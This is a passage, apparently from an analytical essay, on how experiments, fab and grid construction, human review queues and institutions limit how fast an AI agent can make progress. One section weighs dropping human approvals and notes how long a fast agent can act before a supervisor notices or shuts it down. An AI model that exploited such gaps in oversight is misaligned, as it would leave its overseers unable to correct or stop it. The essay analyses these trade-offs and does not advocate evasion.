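The twenty bits are enough only if the theories predict different results. Newton's theory and general relativity differ by roughly one part in a billion for an apple near the ground. Over a fall of one metre that is about a nanometre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. The superintelligence could think of general relativity, but those frames would give it no reason to prefer it to Newton's theory. Yudkowsky allows for this, saying only that general relativity would be a serious hypothesis and perhaps not the leading one. To decide between the theories, the superintelligence would need other data, such as the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had to measure over decades.

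Amodei makes the same point about particle physicists, who have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. An agent that can read the internet can look up known results such as relativity, so it needs experiments only for facts that nobody has recorded, and biology has a great many of those.

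A good enough simulation could supply some experimental results, but simulating a process can take longer than the process itself. Programs that follow every atom in a protein usually advance about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time. Simulating one second of the protein's motion therefore takes 500 trillion steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Even at a million steps a second, the simulation would run for about 16 years.

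Some systems are also chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly. If the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only ten days. Amodei expects even very powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers do now.

The most successful programs avoid simulating every atom. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape almost directly from its sequence, which can save months of laboratory work. But it learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over half a century. Such shortcuts work best where people have already done many similar experiments.

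Amodei's forecast falls between the two positions. He expects powerful AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Since 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate as 100 in one, latency must explain why he treats them differently. In his view, experiments take a certain amount of time and have to be repeated some number of times to learn what nobody can deduce, though many can run in parallel.

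The total time is again n × process, and Amodei gives rough values for both. He thinks each attempt at a new drug might take about a year from start to finish and that "a few tries" might be needed, which comes to several years. His argument doesn't prove that either number is fixed. He expects AI to find laboratory substitutes for some animal experiments, and the people in Yudkowsky's story succeed largely by building faster tools, although they still have to wait for the post.

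### Two results from 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models, with some help from specialised models, had designed new proteins meant to attach to chosen targets. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, said that about 11% of the designs did attach in laboratory tests. If each design has an 11% chance, testing them one at a time takes about nine rounds on average to find one that works. Testing 40 at once gives a 99% chance that at least one will work in the first round. The 99% figure is somewhat optimistic, because designs for a difficult target may all fail together.

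The models replaced a long search with a single round of testing, but they couldn't predict which 11% of the designs would attach to the target, so researchers had to make and test them all. Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine, and the later steps take much longer to test.

The other result came from Anthropic, which announced in September that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. A researcher who had worked in Copenhagen told CNN that a team there had already made essentially the same finding and had shared unpublished work with Claude, so the agents may deserve less credit.

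The search fits Yudkowsky's argument well, because the evidence was already in the databases and somebody only had to look for it. But in early October, nobody yet knew what the system did. A cleverer agent might be able to guess its function from the sequence, but to test the guess, somebody would have to make the enzymes and see what they do to DNA or to a living cell.

### Waits of years and decades

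Tests on animals and people take much longer than the chemistry in the Ginkgo experiment. Amodei says experiments on cells take days or weeks, those on animals take months or more, and those on people often take years. Standard tests of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats last two years, which is most of a rat's life. The US Food and Drug Administration says phase 3 trials, the large studies that normally come before approval, usually last one to four years. The agency also recommends following patients for up to 15 years after some gene therapies.

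| Process | Wall-clock time | Subjective time at fifty times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One round of cell-free protein synthesis | 20 hours | 6 weeks |
| Cancer study in rats | 2 years | 100 years |
| Phase 3 trial | 1–4 years | 50–200 years |
| Follow-up after some gene therapies | Up to 15 years | Up to 750 years |

Clinical trials are slow partly because they test weak drugs. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients, and finding them can take years. Amodei expects AI to design drugs that work much better and so need smaller, quicker trials. He notes that COVID vaccines took nine months to win approval and argues that two months would have been enough.

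A drug's harms can be slow to appear even if its benefits are obvious. Enrolling more patients helps detect rare harms. If a side effect affects one person in a thousand, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. But a trial of 15,000 people for one year can't reveal a harm that begins in the tenth year, even though it collects as many patient-years as a trial of 1,000 people for 15 years.

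Doctors began giving the hormone drug diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women in the 1940s to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties. Studying more patients would not have revealed the cancer within a year, because it took many years to appear.

Early measurements can give a warning, but they can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. When researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, they found that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate.

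To find out whether an early sign predicts a harm twenty years later, somebody has to compare the two in people who took a drug twenty years ago. Records of both may exist for older drugs, and an agent could learn a lot from them quickly. Those records would help less with a drug that works in an entirely new way.

An agent can sometimes act before an experiment has finished. Countries began using COVID vaccines before anyone could have observed their effects after ten years. With a new gene therapy, doctors can treat patients after a short trial and follow them for the next 15 years. The follow-up takes just as long, but treatment doesn't have to wait for it. However, any harm that takes ten years to appear will by then have reached many more people.

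## How quickly can factories, chips and power supplies be built?

An agent that needs more computing power can rent chips if somebody has already made them. If not, it has to wait while others build a chip factory, make the chips and install them in a data centre with enough electricity.

### From bare ground to a running chip

*No Permits No Fabs*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers the construction of 635 chip factories, or *fabs*, between 1990 and 2020. According to TrendForce, they took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, to get from groundbreaking to production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 736 in the United States and 781 in Southeast Asia. *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade group, gives a similar range of 18 to 24 months.

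SemiWiki quotes C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, as saying that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full output. During the ramp-up, engineers adjust the process until few of the chips are faulty. They often can't tell whether a change has worked until the chips are finished many weeks later. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei allows five to seven years to develop the technology for a new generation of chips, build the capacity and ramp it up.

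A fab makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. An advanced wafer goes through 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. EmbeddedRelated quotes an industry estimate of 12 weeks to process an average wafer and 14 to 20 for an advanced one, plus up to six weeks for packaging and testing. Packaging means cutting up the wafer and mounting the chips with their electrical connections. AI chips usually get their fast memory at this stage. Another fab can make the memory while the wafer is being processed, but it has to be ready in time for packaging.

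The chips then need a building and a power supply. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes two to three years to build, and that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

| Stage | Usual duration | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Building an advanced fab | 2–3 years | A site and permits |
| Ramping it up | 1–2 years | The fab |
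| Making an advanced wafer | 14–20 weeks | A working fab |
| Packaging and testing | Up to 6 weeks | The wafer and the memory |
| Building a data centre | 2–3 years | A site and permits |
| Building a transmission line | 4–8 years | A route and permits |

Taking the middle of each range, doing all this in sequence would take about 13 years. But work on the fab, the data centre and the transmission line can start on the same day. The chips would be ready after about four and a half years and the line after six, so the line sets the finish date. An agent that could generate its own power at the site would finish a year and a half sooner. If an existing fab also has room for its order, the chips take about five months, and the data centre takes longest.

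### Buying time with money

Project managers call spending more to finish sooner *schedule crashing*. The usual methods are extra crews, night shifts and making parts elsewhere in advance. A second crew can put up the other half of a building, but it can't make concrete harden sooner. Heat and additives can speed up hardening, within limits. More deposition machines let a chip factory coat more wafers with thin films at once, but each film takes just as long to form. Testing whether a chip survives 1,000 hours of use takes about six weeks, unless engineers run the chip hotter and accept more doubt about what the result means.

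Each month saved tends to cost more than the one before. Suppose a data centre needs a building, which takes 20 months, and a grid connection, which takes 16, and work on both starts at the same time. Night shifts can save up to four months on the building at $5 million a month, and working around the clock can save two more at $20 million a month. The grid company can finish at most one month sooner, for $50 million. The first four months saved cost $5 million each. The fifth costs $70 million, because the building and the connection both have to be ready sooner. A sixth month can't be saved, because the grid company can't finish any earlier.

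In a famous case of crashing, a shipyard in Richmond, California, launched the cargo ship *Robert E. Peary* on 12 November 1942, four days and fifteen and a half hours after laying its keel. The first ships of this design had taken about 230 days. Workers had built large sections of the *Peary* beforehand, so the four days covered only the work that had to be done on the slipway. American yards never made this their normal pace, but their average fell to about six weeks.

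Factories can also go up much faster than they usually do. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, note that Tesla's Shanghai plant was making trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. They estimate that a robot factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build and would take six to nine with unlimited money, while similar projects take two years or more in most Western countries. Concrete takes as long to harden in China as in the West, so most of the difference must come from how people organise and approve the work.

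Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting for machines. FabTime (2005), a newsletter from a company that sells scheduling software to fabs, reports that fabs commonly aim to finish wafers in three times the pure processing time. A wafer that takes 12 weeks would then need only four weeks of processing. Staff can rush a batch through in 1.15 times the processing time, or 4.6 weeks, by carrying it from machine to machine and keeping each machine free for it. This could speed up learning during a ramp-up, since a year fits eleven 4.6-week rounds but only four 12-week rounds. However, FabTime recommends rushing no more than one or two batches at once, because rushed batches delay all the others and interfere with each other.

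To make every wafer faster, a fab has to keep its machines less busy. FabTime gives an approximate formula for a single machine:

X = 1 + V × U/(1 − U)

X is the total time divided by the processing time, U is the share of the time that the machine is busy, and V measures how irregular arrivals and processing times are. If V is 0.35, X is 3 for a machine that is busy 85% of the time and 1.35 for one that is busy 50%. If this held for the whole fab, going from 85% to 50% would cut the time to make a wafer from 12 weeks to 5.4, but the fab would make 41% fewer wafers unless it had 1.7 times as many machines. Cloud companies make a similar trade when they serve fewer customers in each pass of a language model so that each gets a faster reply.

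### Shortages in 2026

AI companies wanted more memory in 2026 than the world's fabs could make. On 7 August SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, committed about $38 billion to two new fabs. StorageReview's *Micron and SK hynix Commit Billions to Memory Capacity* gives 22 months from groundbreaking to the first cleanroom for one and 23 for the other, so neither will relieve the shortage before the end of 2028. SK hynix has a strong reason to hurry, but HotHardware's *SK Hynix Accelerates New Fab Timeline As AI Memory Demand Surges* reports that the company moved the opening of an earlier fab forward by only three months, to February 2027.

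Its American competitor Micron got a cleanroom faster by buying a plant in Taiwan that already had one, for roughly $2 billion according to TrendForce. The deal saved Micron a long wait because the construction was already done, but it didn't add to the world's supply of cleanrooms.

Buyers with enough money can also take memory from other users. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders took up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall about 14% in 2026. A single agent that could outbid phone makers would therefore pay a high price rather than wait two years. But AI companies together can't buy more memory than factories produce, however much they bid.

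Packaging capacity was also short. Wei said in July that TSMC's shortage was limiting his customers' growth and that he would welcome a rival's alternative. TSMC could have built more capacity a few years earlier, but it didn't know how much demand to expect. Wei joked that each customer tells him the truth about its needs, but that the combined total isn't true. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter* reports that in January he admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand would last. TSMC was then planning to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, and by July it had raised that to $60–64 billion.

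Some shortages are a normal result of sensible planning. Suppose a company loses c on each unit of unused capacity and g in profit on each unit it lacks. It should keep building until the chance of a shortage falls to c/(c + g). If c is $1, that chance is one in three when g is $2 and 1% when g is $99. The more an agent loses by waiting, the more spare capacity it should order in advance.

A manufacturer can also keep half-finished goods, such as finished wafers awaiting packaging, so that most of the production time has already passed when it needs more products. EmbeddedRelated describes manufacturers that do this, one of which could turn its stored wafers into products within three weeks.

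AI's growth so far has relied heavily on capacity that companies built for other purposes. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch their fabs to AI chips. Once they have switched that capacity over, further growth has to wait for new fabs.

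Electricity was another bottleneck. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that the IEA's new *World Energy Outlook* lists delays in grid connections among the limits on data centre growth, and that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support. Grid companies face the same forecasting problem as Wei, because developers won't build all of these projects. Some developers build before the grid can supply all the power they need. Elon Musk's xAI said it built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines while it waited for more grid power.

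Most of the 2026 shortages therefore arose because nobody had ordered the capacity in time. An agent that needs capacity in 2026 would have had to order it in 2023, so unless it can buy someone else's, it is short of time. If an agent can foresee its needs three years ahead, it is more likely to be limited by money or by confidence in its forecasts. Faster thinking might improve those forecasts, though future demand also depends on what its competitors and customers decide.

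### Machines that build machines

If machines could do all the work of building more machines, production could grow exponentially. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, so a thousandfold expansion would take about ten years if output doubled every year, or about ten weeks if it doubled every week.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly an automated economy could double its output, using US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. It assumes that AI and robots replace all human labour but that production methods stay as they were in 2017. If the economy reinvested as much as it could, its output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

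Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. The number of robots couldn't double that quickly, because making more of them also takes mines, power stations and factories. He expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the next about two.

Construction delays matter more as other things speed up. Let r be the rate at which the economy would grow if new machines started work at once. If they start L years after the investment in them, the actual growth rate g satisfies

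g = r × e^(−gL)

because the machines starting work today come from the smaller economy of L years ago. With a delay of one year, an economy that could otherwise double every year takes about 19 months to double. One that could otherwise double every week takes about 14 weeks. Making everything except construction 52 times as fast therefore speeds up growth only about sixfold.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar process in which AI and robots build chip factories, and the extra chips run more and better AI. According to the paper, there would be delays of years at first because chip factories take so long to build, but the doubling time could eventually fall to months or less. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. They describe three phases,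 in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without people, and finally factories build things atom by atom.

The case for such short doubling times relies on comparisons with living things. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in about two days, and a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about ten days. These organisms show that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly using ordinary materials. But they are small, and none of them has to make anything like an advanced chip. Bacteria and flies also feed on complex molecules that other organisms have made. Duckweed makes its own from sunlight, water and minerals, which is closer to what an automated economy would have to do.

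Energy is a harder obstacle for current technology. A solar panel takes roughly a year to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. Even if all solar output went into making more panels, capacity could double only about every eight months. To double every week, panels would have to produce the energy used to make them in ten days. Binder expects a doubling time closer to two years if the economy gives up fossil fuels at today's costs.

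Past emergencies give some evidence of how fast human workers can expand production. Denain and Rivière found that American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Much of that growth came from converting car factories. Synthetic rubber, which had almost no industry to convert, took four years to build up. Robot production would start with a shortage of parts. If all the precision gears the world makes went into humanoid robots, they would be enough for about 500,000 a year, thirty times the number built in 2025.

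Binder considers the objection that machines may never do some jobs. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, and a thousandfold expansion needs ten, so the larger expansion depends on his further assumption that the remaining tasks would be automated by then. He expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because countries that allowed the robots would become much richer than those that didn't.

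Fast reproduction would also make energy, rather than time, the scarce resource. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew a thousandfold along with output, it would equal a sixth of that sunlight. The economy would reach that point in ten years if it doubled every year, or in ten weeks if it doubled every week. After that, an agent that wanted to keep growing would soon run short of energy, however long it was willing to wait.

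## What does waiting for people cost a fast agent?

Even an agent with all the chips and electricity it needs may have to wait for a person to answer a question or approve a purchase. At fifty times human speed, a one-hour wait is fifty subjective hours, or about two days. If the agent asks at five on Friday afternoon and a manager replies at nine on Monday morning, the wait is more than four subjective months.

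The wait usually matters less than this suggests, because an agent with other work can switch to it. Suppose an agent has to write a report, which takes an hour and then needs an hour for a manager to approve, and a program, which takes three hours and needs no approval. If the agent writes the report first, it can write the program while the manager reads, and everything is ready after four hours. An instant approval would not have saved any time. If it writes the program first, the work takes five hours, because the agent has nothing left to do during the approval. In the formula m × d, m for the approval is zero when the report comes first and one hour per hour when the program does.

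An agent can also keep working by guessing the answer to its request. If its manager approves nine requests in ten, it can carry on as if the answer were yes and throw away the work if the answer is no. This uses computing power to save time. It works less well for a series of requests, since the chance of ten approvals in a row is about 35%, and it doesn't work for steps that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment.

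Waits add up when each question depends on the last answer. A manager might answer twenty separate questions in an hour if they arrive in one message. But if the agent can't write each question until it has the answer to the previous one, and each answer takes an hour, twenty questions take twenty hours.

### Queues

A busy reviewer makes people wait much longer than the review itself takes. Suppose one reviewer can check an average of ten items a day, and both the arrival of items and the length of reviews vary at random. In the simplest model, if a items arrive each day, the average time from arrival to decision is

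W = 1/(10 − a) days

This is the formula for a busy factory machine with V equal to 1.

| Items arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of items with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

At 9.5 items a day, the reviewer still has some free time on average, but can't use it to review work that hasn't arrived yet. Each burst of work therefore leaves a backlog that takes a long time to clear. A faster agent can cause this problem for itself. If it goes from submitting 8 items a day to 9.5, it submits 19% more work and waits four times as long for each decision.

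A second reviewer working from the same queue would cut the average turnaround from two eight-hour working days to about an hour. An agent in this position is short of reviewers, and its operator can often hire more. Hiring doesn't shorten the review itself, which averages 48 minutes, or forty subjective hours for the agent. It also doesn't help if only one person, such as a judge or a minister, has the authority to decide.

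### How much human judgment a task needs

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how much work an agent's user has to do. A task consists of E decisions. For a share ν of them, which Liang calls novel, the agent can't predict what the user wants, so the user has to say. The user also checks the agent's work, corrects its mistakes and divides the task into manageable pieces. If the time for each of these grows in proportion to E, total human effort is

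H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three values of c are the effort per decision for checking, correcting and dividing. A better agent makes the sum in brackets smaller, but a task twice as big still takes twice as much human effort. The part that needs a person limits the speedup in the same way as the indivisible part in Amdahl's law.

This is a model, not a measurement. Liang calls the formula essentially bookkeeping because it follows directly from the assumptions, and the paper's simulations use the same assumptions.

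Human effort is also different from delay, which depends on whether the agent can ask all its questions at once. In Liang's version of the model for teams, the best team for a task of 5,000 decisions without AI has 100 people and finishes in 100 units of time. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the best team has 18 people and finishes in 55. Total human effort falls by about 90%, but the project takes only 45% less time, partly because Liang assumes that people need more time to fit their work together when agents help them produce more of it. Without that assumption, the team would finish in about 32 units of time.

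More reliable agents need fewer checks. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and a person checks often enough that each stretch between checks has at least an 80% chance of being error-free. An agent that gets 95% of steps right needs a check every four steps, or 250 checks. An agent that gets 99% right needs about 45, and one that gets 99.9% right needs about four. If each check takes an hour, the total wait is about ten days for the least reliable agent and about four hours for the most reliable.

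The model's assumptions can also fail. One general instruction may settle many decisions, and automatic tests can replace some human checking. An agent may also learn what its user wants during the task and need to ask less and less, which Liang considers the most likely way for the model to be wrong. The model leaves out agents that pursue their own goals. Such an agent wouldn't need a person to set its goals, but it might still need one to sign a contract or unlock a laboratory.

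### What happened to software developers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they go into the product. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

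The company's pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after it. With the higher volume, that is about 1.7 times as many reviews with comments, from 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer therefore did about as much careful reviewing as before, and most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or had no human review.

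He and his colleagues also measured the time from a developer's first saved change to the end of the review. Among pull requests that received written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and 73 hours in 2026. For an agent working at fifty times human speed, 114 hours would be nearly eight subjective months. Delays across the company fell in 2026 mainly because fewer changes went through careful review; the average reviewer didn't get faster.

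AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a decision, even after controlling for size and author. This may be because reviewers found them harder to understand, or because developers used AI for harder changes.

Developers later had to undo about the same share of changes as before. That is some evidence that lighter review did no immediate harm, but it wouldn't reveal undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. The gains may also be smaller elsewhere, because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools and its developers chose when to start using them.

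In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Developers who used everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents saved up to 180% more sets of changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work in the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (a ρ of −3 in the CES formula) between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs had equal weight, an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26% unless people also did more. Developers' output rose slightly more than that, perhaps because the newer tools also help with some of the later stages.

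Releases are an imperfect measure because one release can contain any number of changes, so a developer who publishes 30% more releases may also be putting much more into each. However, the study also found that although the number of new apps had generally grown across four app marketplaces, use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased on any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to find them. Hiring more code reviewers won't help if the limit is people's attention.

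Neither study shows that calendar time was the scarce resource. The company was short of reviewers' working hours, so it used fewer of them on each change. It could have kept its old standard of review by paying more people to review code.

### Months to find a flaw, years to replace it

Replacing a technology that many organisations share takes much longer than reviewing code. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They dated the findings to "recent months" but withheld the exact dates. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

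Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new methods, as Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports. The NSA and two other government bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the switch was already a multi-year project. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) describes the original schedule for national security systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) sets out a faster one for high-value federal systems, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 and a pilot project due by the end of 2027.

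Earlier replacements of cryptographic methods took decades. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of Triple DES, an encryption method. Its successor became a standard in 2001, but NIST didn't disallow Triple DES until 2024. In 2005 researchers found that SHA-1, a method for detecting changes to data, was weaker than it should have been, and NIST recommends phasing it out completely by the end of 2030.

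One reason is that two computers can communicate securely only if both support the same method, so an organisation can't drop the old one until its partners have adopted the new one. Owners also have to replace devices that can't use longer keys. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* mentions a similar problem with the mechanisms that devices use to check their own built-in software. A fast agent could write new software for all these systems, but that would not replace a chip in a machine already in use.

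Much of the switch can happen quickly, though, because a few browser makers and cloud companies can update many connections at once. Coin Insider also reports that, according to the internet company Cloudflare, 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already had post-quantum encryption. The remaining systems take longer, and an attacker needs only one that still uses the old method.

OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but after the discoveries they moved the date to the first half of 2027. The technical work presumably didn't shrink, so most of the time they cut must have been time when other projects came first.

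### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of his work with Sayash Kapoor, he compares AI to electricity in factories. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a central steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the building and the work. If AI is similar, a company will gain little from a fast agent until it changes who does which work and who approves it.

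Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a stronger claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. That looks wrong for AI research. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October 2026, and most of its customers can't have reorganised their work around each in turn. The claim is more plausible for skills that an agent can learn only from experience in real workplaces.

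One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that adoption is slow, especially where safety is critical, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to play down AI's impact. The speed of adoption depends partly on who has to agree. A person can start using a chatbot without permission, but a hospital that wants an agent to prescribe drugs needs doctors, insurers and regulators to agree.

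Unmitigated Risk's *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* argues that institutions move quickly when something matters enough, citing Ukraine's drone industry and Tesla. The author picked both successes in hindsight, but they show that a war or a strong competitor can shorten delays that had seemed normal. Competition can also let a company avoid a slow institution. If one country takes three years to approve a factory and another takes six months, a company that can build in either place needs to wait only six months.

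Some delays exist to give people time, and shortening them defeats their purpose. US agencies often give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. For an agent working at fifty times human speed, 60 days is equivalent to more than eight years. But if an agency allowed only one day, most of the people affected wouldn't hear about the rule in time to comment.

I find the case for expecting long delays most convincing where many organisations have to change together or where equipment needs replacing. It is weaker where one company controls the whole process and loses money every day it waits.

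### Taking people out of the loop

The faster an agent thinks, the larger the share of a project's time its operator can save by dropping human approvals. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of thinking at human speed and five one-hour approvals, one after another. If a person does the thinking, dropping the approvals cuts the project from 105 hours to 100. If an agent does it at fifty times human speed, the approvals take up five of the project's seven hours, and dropping them cuts it to two.

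Human review has benefits that this calculation leaves out. It is worth the delay if

p × L > w × d

where p is the chance that the review prevents a serious mistake, L is the loss from that mistake, w is the wait in hours and d is the cost of each hour of delay. If an hour's delay costs $1,000 and one review in a thousand prevents a serious mistake, a one-hour review is worthwhile when such a mistake would cost more than $1 million. An operator who ignores losses to other people will drop some reviews that are worth keeping. But if reviewers have so much to do that they approve everything unread, p is close to zero and the review is only a delay.

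Reviewing code also teaches people how a system works, which they need to know if they have to repair it without the agent. This benefit is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the number of mistakes in the short term.

An organisation can keep much of the benefit of human review with less waiting. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without review. A company might require approval before any irreversible change, and let the agent make other changes without waiting, with people checking them afterwards.

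Checking afterwards works only if people can respond before the damage is done. If an agent takes one action a minute and its supervisor needs an hour to notice a mistake and step in, the agent takes about sixty more actions in the meantime. If the supervisor has just gone home for sixteen hours, an agent running at fifty times human speed has the equivalent of more than a month before anyone looks. The same delay applies to a decision to shut it down. Required approvals prevent the agent from acting during the delay by making it wait for a person. Automatic monitors can react much faster than people, but then safety depends on whether they detect the problem.

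When people can't fix something quickly, they can sometimes limit the damage. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA advised agencies to isolate and monitor systems they couldn't upgrade immediately. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it. An agency that finishes its upgrade in 2030 can protect only the messages it sends from then on, not those copied in 2026.

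## Without a deadline, is time scarce at all?

A slow experiment or an unanswered email sets back an agent's goal only if the agent loses something by finishing late. An agent would have as little to lose as possible if nobody could shut it down, no rival wanted what it wants, and it could replace its hardware before it wore out. It would also value a result in a million years as much as the same result today, so its discount factor would be exactly 1.

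Suppose this agent wants to prove as many theorems as it can, and each proof takes some energy. The total depends on how much energy the agent collects, not on when it uses it. Another star would allow many more proofs but another century would add none, so energy and matter have positive shadow prices and time has a shadow price of zero. The agent loses nothing by waiting eight years for a transmission line, even if the wait is 400 subjective years.

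The agent's supply of matter is finite because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. At a tenth of that speed, it could reach a thousandth as much matter. The agent has far more time than it is likely to need. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and protons, if they decay at all, last at least 10^34 years on average.

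### What a year of delay loses

Some of the matter and energy is lost while the agent waits. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it has 10^13 stars, that each could power computers doing 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds at once. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10^29 fewer lives. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

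Bostrom nevertheless concluded that anyone who wants as many happy lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed. On his figures, the supercluster could support 10^45 lives over a billion years, so a year's delay loses 10^36 of them. Adding one percentage point to the risk that nobody ever settles the supercluster loses 10^43. He therefore valued a one-point reduction in that risk at more than ten million years of delay.

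Ord measures a different loss, the galaxies that the expansion of the universe puts permanently out of reach. About three are lost each year, or one in five billion of those now reachable.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but about 55 galaxies |

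He answers "Not really" to the question of whether there is reason to rush. Suppose engineers spend a million years raising a spacecraft's speed from 50% to 51% of the speed of light. The volume it can reach grows as the cube of its speed, so the extra speed increases that volume by 6%, while the delay reduces it by only 0.02%.

The starlight lost to empty space in the meantime may matter even less. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass over their lifetimes, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. An agent that could use black holes for energy would lose very little by letting the stars burn for a while. An agent that could use only starlight would lose more, because a star like the Sun shines for only about ten billion years.

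### Running slowly to save energy

If energy is scarce and time is not, the agent should be willing to think more slowly to save energy. An ordinary chip constantly erases bits by overwriting them. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

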